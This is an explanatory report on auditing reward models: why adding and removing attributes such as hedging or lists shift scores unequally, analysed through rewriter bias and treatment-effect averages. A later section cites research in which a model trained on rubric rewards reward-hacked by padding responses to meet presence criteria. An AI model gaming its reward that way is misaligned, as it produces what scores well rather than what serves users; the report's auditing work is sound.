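# Why adding and removing a text attribute shift reward model scores by different amounts

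## Adding and removing an attribute: what is measured

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to indicate how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these scores in place of human judgment, since people cannot grade every response that training produces. Auditors of reward models want to know what affects the score, including whether attributes such as flattery or a bulleted list raise it when they should not. One way to find out is to have a language model rewrite a response so that it gains or loses an attribute, then compare the scores before and after. Adding an attribute often changes the score by a different amount than removing it does.

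### Where the scores come from and where they go

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person chose and the other of which that person rejected. In the standard recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, developers take a language model, attach a small output layer that produces one number, and train the whole so that the chosen response outscores the rejected one. A formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$ with scores $R(x,y)$ and $R(x,y')$,

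$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(R(x,y) - R(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses to a prompt have the same score, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. If one scores 2 points higher, its chance is about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) therefore point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same amount to every score for a prompt would leave the fit to human choices unchanged, even if that amount varied from prompt to prompt. So a score of 3 for an answer to a cooking question and a score of 1 for an answer to a tax question do not show that the cooking answer is better.

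*RewardBench 2* (2025) describes uses of the scores from data curation to reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, developers generate several responses to each prompt, rank them by score and train on the best. Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of N candidates without changing the language model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The trained model therefore tends to produce more of whatever the scores favour. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) calls reward models the predominant mechanism in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and warns that noisy training data can lead them to favour sycophancy or superficial style.

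Hedging is a useful running example. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) compared answers of the form "The answer is…" with the same answers behind the prefix "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". All five reward models tested tended to score the direct version higher, even when the answer was wrong. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at ranking it above an incorrect one by 22.6% on average. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reported the same pattern earlier, with a mean score of 4.03 for plain statements and −1.86 for statements with weakening phrases.

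### Why auditors compare pairs

Subtracting the mean score of unhedged responses from that of hedged ones doesn't isolate a reward model's response to hedging. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive method and explains that the two groups may also differ in other ways. If the negative reviews in a dataset contain more typos and sloppier formatting, for example, the difference in mean scores between positive and negative reviews reflects those flaws as well as sentiment. An auditor could then find a large "effect" of sentiment on a reward model that is insensitive to it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rejects simple correlation analysis for the same reason, that it "can conflate multiple features".

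People and language models also hedge more on some questions than on others. If the hedged responses more often answer medical questions and the unhedged ones more often answer trivia, the naive difference also includes any arbitrary offset between scores on medical and trivia prompts.

Reber and colleagues put typos into film reviews, but only into reviews that began with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect its score, yet the naive method made an initial vowel appear to lower the score, and by more as the share of misspelled words rose. On several leading reward models and ordinary datasets, the naive method also gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than their rewriting method did, and smaller effects for sentiment.

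A counterfactual pair avoids both problems. It consists of two responses to the same prompt that ideally differ only in the attribute. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the prompt's offset and the effect of everything else the two texts share. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines a reward model's "bias strength" toward an attribute as the average, over prompts and pairs, of the score with the attribute minus the score without it.

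Fein and colleagues could write their response pairs with a fixed template because their answers were a few words long, but a template cannot remove the hedging from a four-paragraph reply about a rash. For longer responses, auditors use a rewriter, a language model told to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. Wang and colleagues rewrite each sampled response into one version with the attribute and one without. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the double rewrite from Reber and colleagues, in which a second rewrite restores the attribute to its original state and the auditor compares the two rewritten texts. The simplest design compares the original response with a single rewrite of it, and it shows the difference between adding and removing an attribute most plainly.

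### Two edits and their signs

The scores in the following two examples are invented. In the first, a language model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "The answer is Canberra", which the reward model scores at 2.0. The rewriter adds a hedge, producing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra", and the score drops to 0.5. In the second, the language model is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and answers "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the bridge opened in 1932", which scores −0.4. The rewriter removes the hedge, producing "The bridge opened in 1932", and the score rises to 0.5.

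| Edit | Score before | Score after | Shift (after minus before) | Effect of hedging (with minus without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a hedge to the Canberra answer | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Remove the hedge from the bridge answer | −0.4 | 0.5 | +0.9 | −0.9 |

The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse because they can differ in sign. A *shift* is the score after the edit minus the score before it. An *effect* is the score with the attribute minus the score without it, whichever version came first. The two are equal when the edit adds the attribute and have opposite signs when the edit removes it. Hedging lowers the score in both rows, so both effects are negative, but the shift is negative when hedging is added and positive when it is removed.

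Adding the two shifts gives −1.5 + 0.9 = −0.6. Had the edits been equal and opposite, the sum would have been zero.

### Which average each edit estimates

Statisticians describe this kind of comparison with *potential outcomes*. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain, each unit (a patient, for instance) has one outcome that would follow if it received a treatment and another that would follow if it did not. The causal effect is the difference between the two outcomes, but nobody can observe both, because each patient either receives the treatment or does not.

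For reward models, the treatment is the attribute. Let $W = 1$ if a response has the attribute and $W = 0$ if it lacks it. Following Reber and colleagues, write $Y(1)$ for the version of a response that has the attribute and $Y(0)$ for the version that lacks it but is otherwise identical. A dataset contains only one of these versions. Unlike doctors, who can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated, auditors can have the missing version written and scored. How far they can trust the result depends on how closely the rewrite matches the version they wanted.

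The effect for one response is $R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))$. It will vary from response to response, so an auditor reports an average, and has to say over which responses. The average over responses that naturally have the attribute goes by the name of the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W = 1\big].$$

Over responses that naturally lack it, the same average is the ATU (U for untreated):

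$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W = 0\big].$$

The average over all responses, the ATE, weights the two by how common each kind of response is. If a share $p$ of responses has the attribute,

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big] = p\,\text{ATT} + (1-p)\,\text{ATU}.$$

These definitions also show exactly what the naive method measures. Adding and subtracting the mean of $R(X,Y(0))$ among responses with the attribute turns the difference in means into

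$$\text{ATT} + \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\big]\Big).$$

The bracketed term compares hedged responses whose hedges have been removed with responses that never had any. Since neither group contains hedges, the term reflects other differences between them, including question difficulty and typos.

Now the two edits. One cannot add hedging to a response that already hedges, at least when the attribute is a matter of yes or no, and one cannot remove it from a response that has none. Auditors therefore run the addition on responses lacking the attribute and the removal on responses having it. With $\text{Re}(Y,w)$ for the rewriter's attempt to put response $Y$ into state $w$, the mean shifts are

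$$S_{\text{add}} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,\text{Re}(Y,1)) - R(X,Y) \mid W=0\big],$$

$$S_{\text{remove}} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,\text{Re}(Y,0)) - R(X,Y) \mid W=1\big],$$

and the *add-remove gap* is their sum, $G = S_{\text{add}} + S_{\text{remove}}$.

Suppose for a moment that the rewriter is perfect, so that it always produces the missing version exactly. Substituting into the definitions, the add shift equals the ATU and the removal shift equals minus the ATT, which leaves

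$$G = \text{ATU} - \text{ATT}.$$

So even flawless rewriting doesn't guarantee a zero gap. The two edits estimate averages over different responses, and Reber and colleagues see "no reason to expect these quantities to align in general"; in their own measurements the two sometimes differ substantially. If the table's figures were the averages for a whole dataset in which one response in five hedges, the ATT would be −0.9, the ATU −1.5 and the ATE 0.2 × (−0.9) + 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.38. An auditor would put the penalty at 0.9 after only removing hedges, or at 1.5 after only adding them. Both figures would be correct, and which one to use depends on what the scores are for.

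If the attribute lowers the score, a negative gap $G$ means that adding the attribute changes the score by more than removing it does. If the attribute raises the score, a negative $G$ means that adding it changes the score by less than removing it does.

### Why a single pair cannot show a gap

It is tempting to read a gap as a kind of loss aversion, as though the reward model minded losing an attribute more than it welcomed gaining one. Reber and colleagues do mention, citing Kahneman and Tversky's work on decisions under risk, that human preferences are often asymmetric and that one might expect the same of reward models. For a model that scores one response at a time, a literal version of this is impossible. Fix a prompt $x$ and two texts, $y_0$ without the attribute and $y_1$ with it. Going from $y_0$ to $y_1$ and going from $y_1$ to $y_0$ shift the score by

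$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0) \quad\text{and}\quad R(x,y_0) - R(x,y_1),$$

$$\text{and}\quad \big[R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)\big] + \big[R(x,y_0) - R(x,y_1)\big] = 0.$$

Swapping the order of two texts changes the sign of their score difference but not its size. This holds for any function $R$, however biased or irregular, as long as the same text gets the same score each time. Loss aversion in people depends on a reference point, which is their knowledge of what they had before. The reward model receives a prompt and a finished response, with no record of an earlier draft, so it has no reference point for a loss.

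The proof does not apply to every system called a reward model. Lambert treats language models that act as judges as a separate type, whose instructions typically contain two responses at once. *RRC* (2026) similarly distinguishes discriminative reward models, which predict a score for each response directly, from generative ones, which developers usually train to make comparative judgments. If a judge favors whichever response comes first, reversing the order can change the size of the measured difference as well as its sign, so even a fixed pair can show a gap between adding and removing the attribute. The rest of this report covers only models that score one response at a time.

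For those models, a gap can arise only if the two edits run between different pairs of texts. In the worked example they do, since one edit concerns Canberra and the other a bridge. The same requirement applies within a single prompt. Suppose the rewriter hedges the Canberra answer and is then asked to remove the hedge. If it returns "The answer is Canberra" word for word, the two shifts cancel. If it returns "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the removal ends on a new text with its own score, and the shifts may not cancel.

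In *RewardExplainer*, a recent audit, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two responses to each prompt and identified a behaviour that was present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the lower-scoring one. They added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and counted how often the score moved in the expected direction. With their best-performing explainer on the reward model FsfairX, additions succeeded 65.33% of the time and removals 58.55%. Additions succeeded more often in 21 of the 24 reported combinations of reward model and explanation method. Because these are success rates and not mean shifts, they do not measure the difference in how far additions and removals move the score, and He and colleagues did not set out to explain why the rates differ. The results do show that adding and removing the same behaviour,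 under the same prompts, can succeed at different rates when the starting texts differ.

Three explanations could account for a gap. The rewriter may alter more than the attribute, for instance by fixing typos whether it is adding or removing the attribute, so that an unintended gain or loss enters both shifts and does not cancel when they are added. The attribute may also affect the score differently in responses that naturally have it than in those that lack it, because the two groups differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that one reward model strongly favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts. Or the score may respond unevenly to the amount of the attribute, so that a first hedge lowers the score more than a fourth, and edits that span different parts of the range move the score by different amounts. All three can operate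 in the same audit, and because they can shift the gap in opposite directions, a gap of zero does not rule any of them out.

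## First explanation: the rewriter changes more than the attribute

If a rewriter tidies the prose whenever it adds or deletes a hedge, and the reward model scores tidier prose higher, the tidying raises the score in both cases. Adding and deleting the hedge move the score in opposite directions, so the two total shifts differ in size even when the attribute has the same effect on every response.

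### How the bonus produces a gap

For one response, the rewriter bonus is the score of the text the rewriter produced minus the score of the text the auditor wanted, which differs from the original in the attribute and nothing else. The averages over the responses that each edit starts from are

$$b_{\text{add}} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,\text{Re}(Y,1)) - R(X,Y(1)) \mid W=0\big],$$

$$b_{\text{remove}} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,\text{Re}(Y,0)) - R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big].$$

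Reber and colleagues define the same difference for single responses and call it the error of the rewrite. Auditors cannot measure it directly, because the ideal version is exactly the text they lack. But its place in the shifts is easy to work out. A response without the attribute is its own $Y(0)$, so adding and subtracting $R(X,Y(1))$ inside the add shift gives

$$S_{\text{add}} = \text{ATU} + b_{\text{add}}.$$

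The same step for removal, with $R(X,Y(0))$, gives

$$S_{\text{remove}} = -\text{ATT} + b_{\text{remove}},$$

and the sum of the two is

$$G = (\text{ATU} - \text{ATT}) + b_{\text{add}} + b_{\text{remove}}.$$

These identities hold however the reward model combines the features of a text. The attribute's effect changes sign between the two edits, but the effect of tidying does not. Adding the two score changes therefore cancels the attribute's effects and leaves the sum of the two tidying bonuses.

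Suppose an attribute raises the score by 1.0 in every response, and rewriting adds 0.5 whether the edit adds or removes the attribute. The add shift is 1.0 + 0.5 = +1.5, and the removal shift is −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5. Adding the attribute seems to matter three times as much as removing it, even though the two groups of responses are alike and the reward model responds linearly. The gap of +1.0 comes entirely from the 0.5 that rewriting adds to each shift.

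For an attribute that lowers the score by 1.0, such as hedging, the same bonus gives an add shift of −0.5 and a removal shift of +1.5, so removal now appears to have three times the effect. A shared positive bonus enlarges the shift from whichever edit should raise the score and shrinks the other shift. When the attribute's true effect is small, the bonus can reverse the conclusion. If the true effect is +0.3 and the bonus is 0.5, the shifts are +0.8 and +0.2, and an auditor who ran only removals would report that the attribute lowers the score.

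### Typos and initial vowels

The clearest demonstration is an experiment by Reber and colleagues on film reviews from the IMDB dataset. The attribute was whether a review began with a vowel, and its true effect should be zero. They put typos only into the reviews that began with a vowel. The rewriter, GPT-4o, was supposed to change only how a review began, but it also corrected the spelling.

One of their examples, a review with typos, originally scored −7.6. The first rewrite scored −5.6, and so did the second, which restored the original attribute state but not the typos. A review without typos scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1 at the same three stages. The first rewrite therefore raised the misspelled review's score by 2.0 points and left the clean review's score unchanged. In this dataset, every removal of an initial vowel starts from a misspelled review and every addition starts from a clean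 one. If these two examples were typical, the removal shift would be +2.0, the add shift 0 and the gap +2.0, even if the attribute itself had no effect on the score.

The single-rewrite estimator compares originals with their rewrites. As the share of misspelled words rose, its estimate drifted down along with the naive one, because the originals contained typos and the rewrites did not. The double-rewrite estimator compares two texts that GPT-4o has rewritten, and its estimate stayed near zero.

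A feature's correlation with the attribute does not by itself bias the single-rewrite estimate. In another experiment, Reber and colleagues increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in HelpSteer, a dataset of responses with human ratings. The naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness rose, but the single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant. This result probably differs from the spelling result because GPT-4o corrects spelling without being asked, but does not change a response's complexity much when asked to change its helpfulness.

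### Why worse originals gain more

The vowel experiment also shows that the bonus need not be equal in the two directions. Reber and colleagues model a rewriter as something that discards the incidental features of a text, such as wording and punctuation, and replaces them with its own. Let $q$ be what those features contribute to the score of an original, and $m$ what the rewriter's habitual style contributes on average. If these contributions simply add to the rest of the score, the average bonus for a response is $m - q$. With $\bar q_0$ as the mean of $q$ over responses that lack the attribute and $\bar q_1$ as the mean over those that have it,

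$$b_{\text{add}} = m - \bar q_0, \qquad b_{\text{remove}} = m - \bar q_1.$$

The rewriter brings every text to roughly the same level of polish, so less polished texts have more to gain. The misspelled review gained 2.0 points and the clean one gained nothing, but both ended up scoring between −5.6 and −5.1. The bonus should therefore be large for forum posts and film reviews, which need a lot of tidying, and small for responses written by a recent language model. It turns negative if the originals are better than the rewriter's usual style.

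This may bear on the audit by He and colleagues, in which additions to the lower-scoring of two responses succeeded more often than removals from the higher-scoring one. The additions were meant to raise the score and the removals to lower it, so a bonus would help the additions and hinder the removals. The lower-scoring response would also tend to receive a larger bonus. But He and colleagues did not measure a bonus, and other differences between the two starting texts could produce the same result.

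### Evidence that rewriters overstep, and that readers reward it

An instruction to change nothing else may not keep the bonus small. Unnecessary editing can be measured in code, because a researcher who plants a bug knows the smallest possible repair. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked leading language models to fix them. Half the bugs needed a change to only one token, a single word or symbol of code. Among repairs that passed the tests, unnecessary editing averaged 0.195 on a scale where 1 means replacing the whole function. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average by about a third, to 0.131. Larger models and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

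Prose has no such exact measure, but grammar correction comes close. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes how language models tend to make sentences more fluent when the task is only to fix clear errors.

Unrequested changes produce a positive bonus only if they raise the score. Reward models learn from human choices, so human preferences are relevant. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a language model had edited, against 27–28% each for human-written and fully model-written abstracts. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also tended to prefer the model-improved version of scientific texts, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the human original in a substantial share of pairs.

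Language models acting as judges show a similar preference. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had them choose papers for a literature review from the abstracts, and they generally chose those with abstracts written by a language model. The preference held when the abstracts were roughly the same length; without a length limit, the generated abstracts were two or three times as long as the human ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that judges score their own responses higher than reference judgments do, and that this bias is weaker in larger models. An audit that uses a rewriter from the same family as the reward model might inherit some of that bias.

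*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a contrary result. A language model that graded how relevant documents were to a search query did not give higher grades to rewritten versions. This shows that judges do not always prefer rewritten text, but it is weak evidence about style, since rewording a document should not change what it is about.

Reward model scores provide more direct evidence. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite responses twice, so that each returned to its original attribute state. The distribution of scores from the reward model ArmoRM then differed from that of the originals. They found this for sentiment in HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant conversations, and for length in ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers from an internet forum. They describe GPT-4o's output as well formatted and slightly formal, whether it was adding or removing the attribute.

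### Changes that depend on the direction of the edit

The bonus discussed so far comes from polish that the rewriter applies whether it is adding or removing the attribute. Other errors depend on the direction of the rewrite, and some of them do not affect the gap.

Suppose flattery has no effect on the score, but the rewriter adds a useful sentence whenever it adds flattery and deletes one whenever it deletes flattery. If each useful sentence raises the score by 0.5, the shifts are +0.5 and −0.5. The gap is zero, but the auditor has measured an effect that flattery does not have. An off-target change that reverses with the edit distorts the estimated effect, while one that doesn't reverse contributes to the gap.

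Length can change both because of the attribute and because of the rewriter. If a hedge takes $L$ words, adding it lengthens the response by $L$ and deleting it shortens the response by $L$. If the rewriter also adds $e$ extra words each time and each word changes the score by $\lambda$ points, length contributes $\lambda(L+e)$ to the add shift and $\lambda(-L+e)$ to the removal shift. Length then contributes $2\lambda e$ to the gap, because $L$ cancels. This contribution therefore depends on whether rewriters lengthen text even when the instruction doesn't call for it.

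When GPT-4o rewrites a text to change one attribute, it often changes others too. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, gave people and GPT-4o a news article with a summary and told them to change or improve the summary. Across the four versions of the task, GPT-4o made the summary longer in 88% to 100% of its outputs, while people did so in 42% to 69%. In two of the versions, the summary had to meet a length rule, either by losing six words or by gaining 18. GPT-4o still lengthened it 88% of the time when the instruction said "change", and every time when it said "improve".

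But the additions were usually small. In the version with the neutral instruction and a symmetrical rule, the new summary had to differ from the old by more than 12 words, and only 5 of 135 outputs met this requirement. Nearly all the others must have gained a dozen words or fewer. Models also differ in how often they lengthen text. Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, asked models to improve summaries and found that Mistral 7B lengthened them in 59% to 75% of cases, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortened them about 60% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo between 62% and 98%. Both studies left the model free to add or cut text, but an attribute rewrite does not. And if a reward model's scores don't depend on length, added length won't raise them.

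An instruction to add something may also lengthen a text more than an instruction to remove something shortens it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, with rewards from a checklist for each question. Most items were presence criteria, which require certain content, such as three symptoms of a disease. A few were absence criteria, which forbid something, such as a false statement. Over training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When they compared eight stages of training on the same 500 prompts, length correlated with meeting the presence criteria (0.525) but not with meeting the absence criteria (−0.005).

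The correlation with length also varied by type of content. It was 0.421 for safety disclaimers, which are closely related to hedges, but only 0.113 for style and communication. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to people in crisis, found a similar pattern. Longer replies scored better on compassionate engagement but not on the dimensions that call for restraint. *DistressBench* attributes this to longer replies having more chances to satisfy a criterion.

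Instructions to add or remove an attribute resemble presence and absence criteria, respectively, so it is reasonable to infer that additions lengthen a response by more than removals shorten it. That difference in length could contribute to the gap in scores. The inference goes beyond the data, though, because Mahmoud and colleagues studied successive versions of a model in training, not rewrites of a fixed response, and they say that their correlations do not establish causation.

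#### Removals that stop short or go too far

Removal is also harder to complete. According to the grading instructions in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a response meets a presence item when the content appears, but meets an absence item only if nothing anywhere in the response violates it. In the same way, a rewriter can add hedging with one phrase, but to remove hedging it has to find every "perhaps" and "in most cases". If removal leaves a share $r$ of the attribute's effect in place, then

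$$S_{\text{remove}} = -(1-r)\,\text{ATT}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b_{\text{remove}} = r\,\text{ATT}.$$

This bonus has the same sign as the attribute's effect, so it is negative for an attribute that lowers the score. In the opening example, the invented shifts were −1.5 for adding hedging and +0.9 for removing it. If hedging lowered every response's score by 1.5 points, a rewriter that changed nothing else when adding hedges but left 40% of the penalty in place when removing them would produce these shifts.

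Incomplete removal and polish can both affect the score of the same rewrite, as in an ELI5 answer from Reber and colleagues' samples that lists the advantages of solid-state drives. The original scored 0.134, a longer version scored 0.174, and the version GPT-4o then shortened scored 0.163, so about three quarters of the gain from lengthening remained. Some of the remaining gain may come from better formatting, since the original was a run-on list, but the shortened version also kept explanations that the original lacked. Reber and colleagues also warn that safety-trained models tend not to make a response less helpful, so removals of helpfulness could be incomplete too.

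Other removals change more than the attribute. When GPT-4o shortened film reviews, it also removed the HTML tags. When it made a positive response negative, it turned a list of what a criminal justice degree "is able to" provide into a list of what the degree is "unable to" provide. The response's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when a second rewrite restored the positive sentiment. Much of the drop presumably occurred because the answer had become useless or false, rather than because its tone was more negative.

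Such losses are likely when attributes tend to occur together. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a penalty on length. Its responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average, its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. They point out that penalising length discourages hedging. A rewriter that has to shorten a response may likewise start by cutting the hedges. A rewriter that removes sycophancy might well make a reply longer, because when Lamparth and colleagues analysed replies to people describing their own conduct, those endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

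### Attributes with no clear opposite

The derivation assumes that each response has one ideal version with the attribute and one without, which isn't true for some attributes. Reber and colleagues treated sentiment in HH-RLHF as either positive or negative, but many of the responses are neutral. One neutral response, which the dataset labeled negative, asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes "so that they're always the same size, or so they're perfectly square". After GPT-4o rewrote it as positive and then as negative again, it included the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square".

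Here the second edit does not undo the first, because adding positive sentiment takes a text from neutral to positive, while removing it takes a text from positive to negative. The two edits therefore change the sentiment by different amounts. Another response labeled negative called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup. After two rewrites it was "a disappointing example", and the score had dropped from 0.100 to 0.051. A rewriter could follow its instructions and still produce a gap, because the auditor has not defined what the absence of the attribute means. Reber and colleagues say they check for this by reading rewrites and use only datasets in which the attribute is consistently well defined.

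This problem is more likely with helpfulness, politeness and sentiment than with hedging and lists, because their absence is less clearly defined. For example, "not polite" may mean neutral or rude.

### Gaps of the other sign

In the simplest version of this explanation, rewriting adds a positive bonus to the score in both directions. If the attribute has the same average effect in both groups of responses, $G$ must then be positive. A negative gap, such as $G = -0.6$ in the invented hedging figures, contradicts this version.

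Other rewriter errors can produce a negative gap. The table shows what each would do on its own if the attribute's true effect were the same everywhere and larger than the error.

| Rewriter error | Attribute raises the score | Attribute lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both edits improve the text | $G > 0$; adding looks larger | $G > 0$; removing looks larger |
| Both edits damage the text | $G < 0$; removing looks larger | $G < 0$; adding looks larger |
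| Removal is incomplete | $G > 0$; adding looks larger | $G < 0$; adding looks larger |
| Removal also deletes valued content | $G < 0$; removing looks larger | $G < 0$; adding looks larger |

Rewriting may damage a text. In *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, reviewers judged that 14% of a GPT copyeditor's readability corrections made the text worse and about a quarter made no difference. Reber and colleagues' samples include a long forum answer about the website Digg that scored 0.137 at first and 0.110 after GPT-4o had shortened it and lengthened it again. But only a minority of corrections in the copyediting study were harmful, so a negative average bonus is most plausible where the originals are already well written or the attribute is ill defined.

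An auditor can explain any gap after the fact by choosing a rewriter bonus to fit it, because there are four kinds of error to choose from. A negative gap for hedging could come from leftover hedges, but it could equally come from a reward model that penalises hedging more in responses that do not normally contain it. To attribute a gap to the rewriter, an auditor needs evidence about the bonus besides the gap itself, such as a count of the hedges that survived removal, or a second rewrite that restores the attribute and shows what else changed.

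## Second explanation: the two sets of source responses differ

Auditors add an attribute to responses that lack it and remove it from responses that have it, and these two sets of responses usually differ. For example, people and language models use lists more often in recipes than in answers about dates. If a list also raises the score of a recipe more than the score of an answer about a date, removing lists will change scores more than adding them, even with a perfect rewriter. Each shift is then correct for its own set of responses, so the gap between them is not an error.

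### Lists in how-to and factual answers

In this invented example, an auditor collects 100 responses to how-to prompts and 100 responses to factual prompts.

| Prompt type | Responses with a list | Responses without a list | Effect of a list on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How-to | 80 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Factual | 10 | 90 | 0.1 |

The ATT averages the effect over the 90 responses with lists, the ATU over the 110 without, and the ATE over all 200:

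$$\text{ATT} = \frac{80(1.0) + 10(0.1)}{90} = 0.90, \qquad \text{ATU} = \frac{20(1.0) + 90(0.1)}{110} = 0.26, \qquad \text{ATE} = \frac{100(1.0)+100(0.1)}{200} = 0.55.$$

With a perfect rewriter, the add shift is +0.26 and the removal shift is −0.90, so the pooled gap is −0.64. Within each prompt type, adding a list raises the score by as much as removing one lowers it (1.0 for how-to responses). The pooled gap arises because most removals start from how-to responses and most additions start from factual ones, which makes lists seem to matter more than three times as much when the auditor removes them.

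### When the two averages differ

Reber and colleagues' remark that there is no reason to expect the ATT and ATU to agree holds for any treatment, not only for rewritten text. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, sets out the general case by dividing the data into cells, which here could be prompt types. Within cell $w$, a share $p(w)$ of responses have the attribute, and the attribute's average effect is $\tau(w)$. The share over all responses is $p$, and $\mathbb{E}_w$ stands for an average over cells, weighted by their size. If responses with and without the attribute are otherwise comparable within each cell,

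$$\text{ATT} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_w\big[p(w)\,\tau(w)\big]}{p}, \qquad \text{ATU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_w\big[(1-p(w))\,\tau(w)\big]}{1-p}.$$

The two can differ only if both the effect and the frequency of the attribute vary from cell to cell. Subtracting one formula from the other makes the condition exact:

$$\text{ATT} - \text{ATU} = \frac{\text{Cov}\big(p(w),\tau(w)\big)}{p(1-p)},$$

where the covariance weights each cell by its size. In the list example the covariance is 0.1575 and $p$ is 0.45, which gives the difference of 0.64. If lists were equally common under both prompt types, or equally valuable, the covariance and the gap would be zero.

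With a perfect rewriter, the gap $G$ is the negative of this expression, so it is negative whenever the attribute is more common where its effect is more favourable. This holds whether the attribute raises or lowers scores. For example, if writers hedge mostly where hedging lowers the score least, the ATT might be −0.9 and the ATU −1.5, as in the invented hedging figures. A shared polish bonus makes the gap positive. Reinforcement learning should tend to produce negative gaps, because it makes an attribute more common where the reward model scores it more favourably. This is an inference from how the training works, not a measured result.

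The economics paper *Policy Relevant Treatment Effects with Multidimensional Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2024) calls the difference between ATT and ATU "average selection on the gain". It uses a separate term, "average selection bias", for a difference in the two groups' untreated outcomes, which distorts the naive method. Comparing each response with its own rewrite removes that bias but not selection on the gain, which depends on where the attribute naturally occurs.

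*Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) uses the term "treatment effect confounding" when the size of the effect is related to who receives the treatment. Knowing the ATT is then not enough to determine the ATE. In the list example, an auditor could not infer the ATE of 0.55 from the ATT of 0.90.

The measured ATT and ATU can differ substantially. Farahat studied 35,618 job postings on LinkedIn, with remote work as the treatment and the logarithm of salary as the outcome. Using the employers' own records of which jobs were remote, the ATT was 0.140 and the ATU was 0.214, or pay differences of about 15% and 24%. Remote work was more common where its effect was smaller, the reverse of the list example. The difference in log pay was 0.42 in the tenth of postings where remote work was rarest (1.7% of jobs) and 0.05 in the tenth where it was most common (39%).

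*Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026) likewise found that the ATU of job displacement was larger in absolute size than the ATT. The ATE was close to the ATU because the treated share was small. The same applies to rare text attributes. If 2% of responses contain flattery, the ATU has 98% of the weight in the ATE, so additions alone give an estimate close to the ATE.

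### Evidence that effects on reward scores vary

Wang and colleagues ran the most relevant test on a reward model. They measured how Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, responded to seven kinds of formatting, and pooled the results from three rewriters. The model favoured only bold text on 512 prompts from a broad mix of existing datasets, but it also strongly favoured lists on 64 synthetic prompts that asked how to do an everyday task.

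This shows that the effect of a list varies by prompt, but it does not measure the difference between ATT and ATU. Each result is an average over a set of prompts, not over the responses that originally had lists or those that lacked them. To calculate the ATT and ATU, an auditor would also need to know how often lists occur under each kind of prompt. Lists are presumably more common in how-to answers, in which case removing them would have a larger effect than adding them.

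Skywork-V2-8B also tended to score responses higher when a rewriter tripled the spaces between words. This happened for most conversational topics, but not all. Wang and colleagues search for biases one topic at a time because they expect biases to differ between topics.

The effect of hedging may vary too. He and colleagues list six potential biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for more definitive wording and for precise uncertainty ranges or caveats. These two preferences are not exact opposites, since "80–90% confidence" gives information that "I think" does not. But a rewriter told to remove hedging might delete both kinds of phrase, raising the scores of some responses and lowering those of others.

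*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a related result. Reward models scored single tokens (words or parts of words) as replies to prompts about the best and the worst thing ever. The framing of the prompt affected how sensitive the scores were to a token's suitability. Some noncommittal replies, such as "depends", scored highly under both framings.

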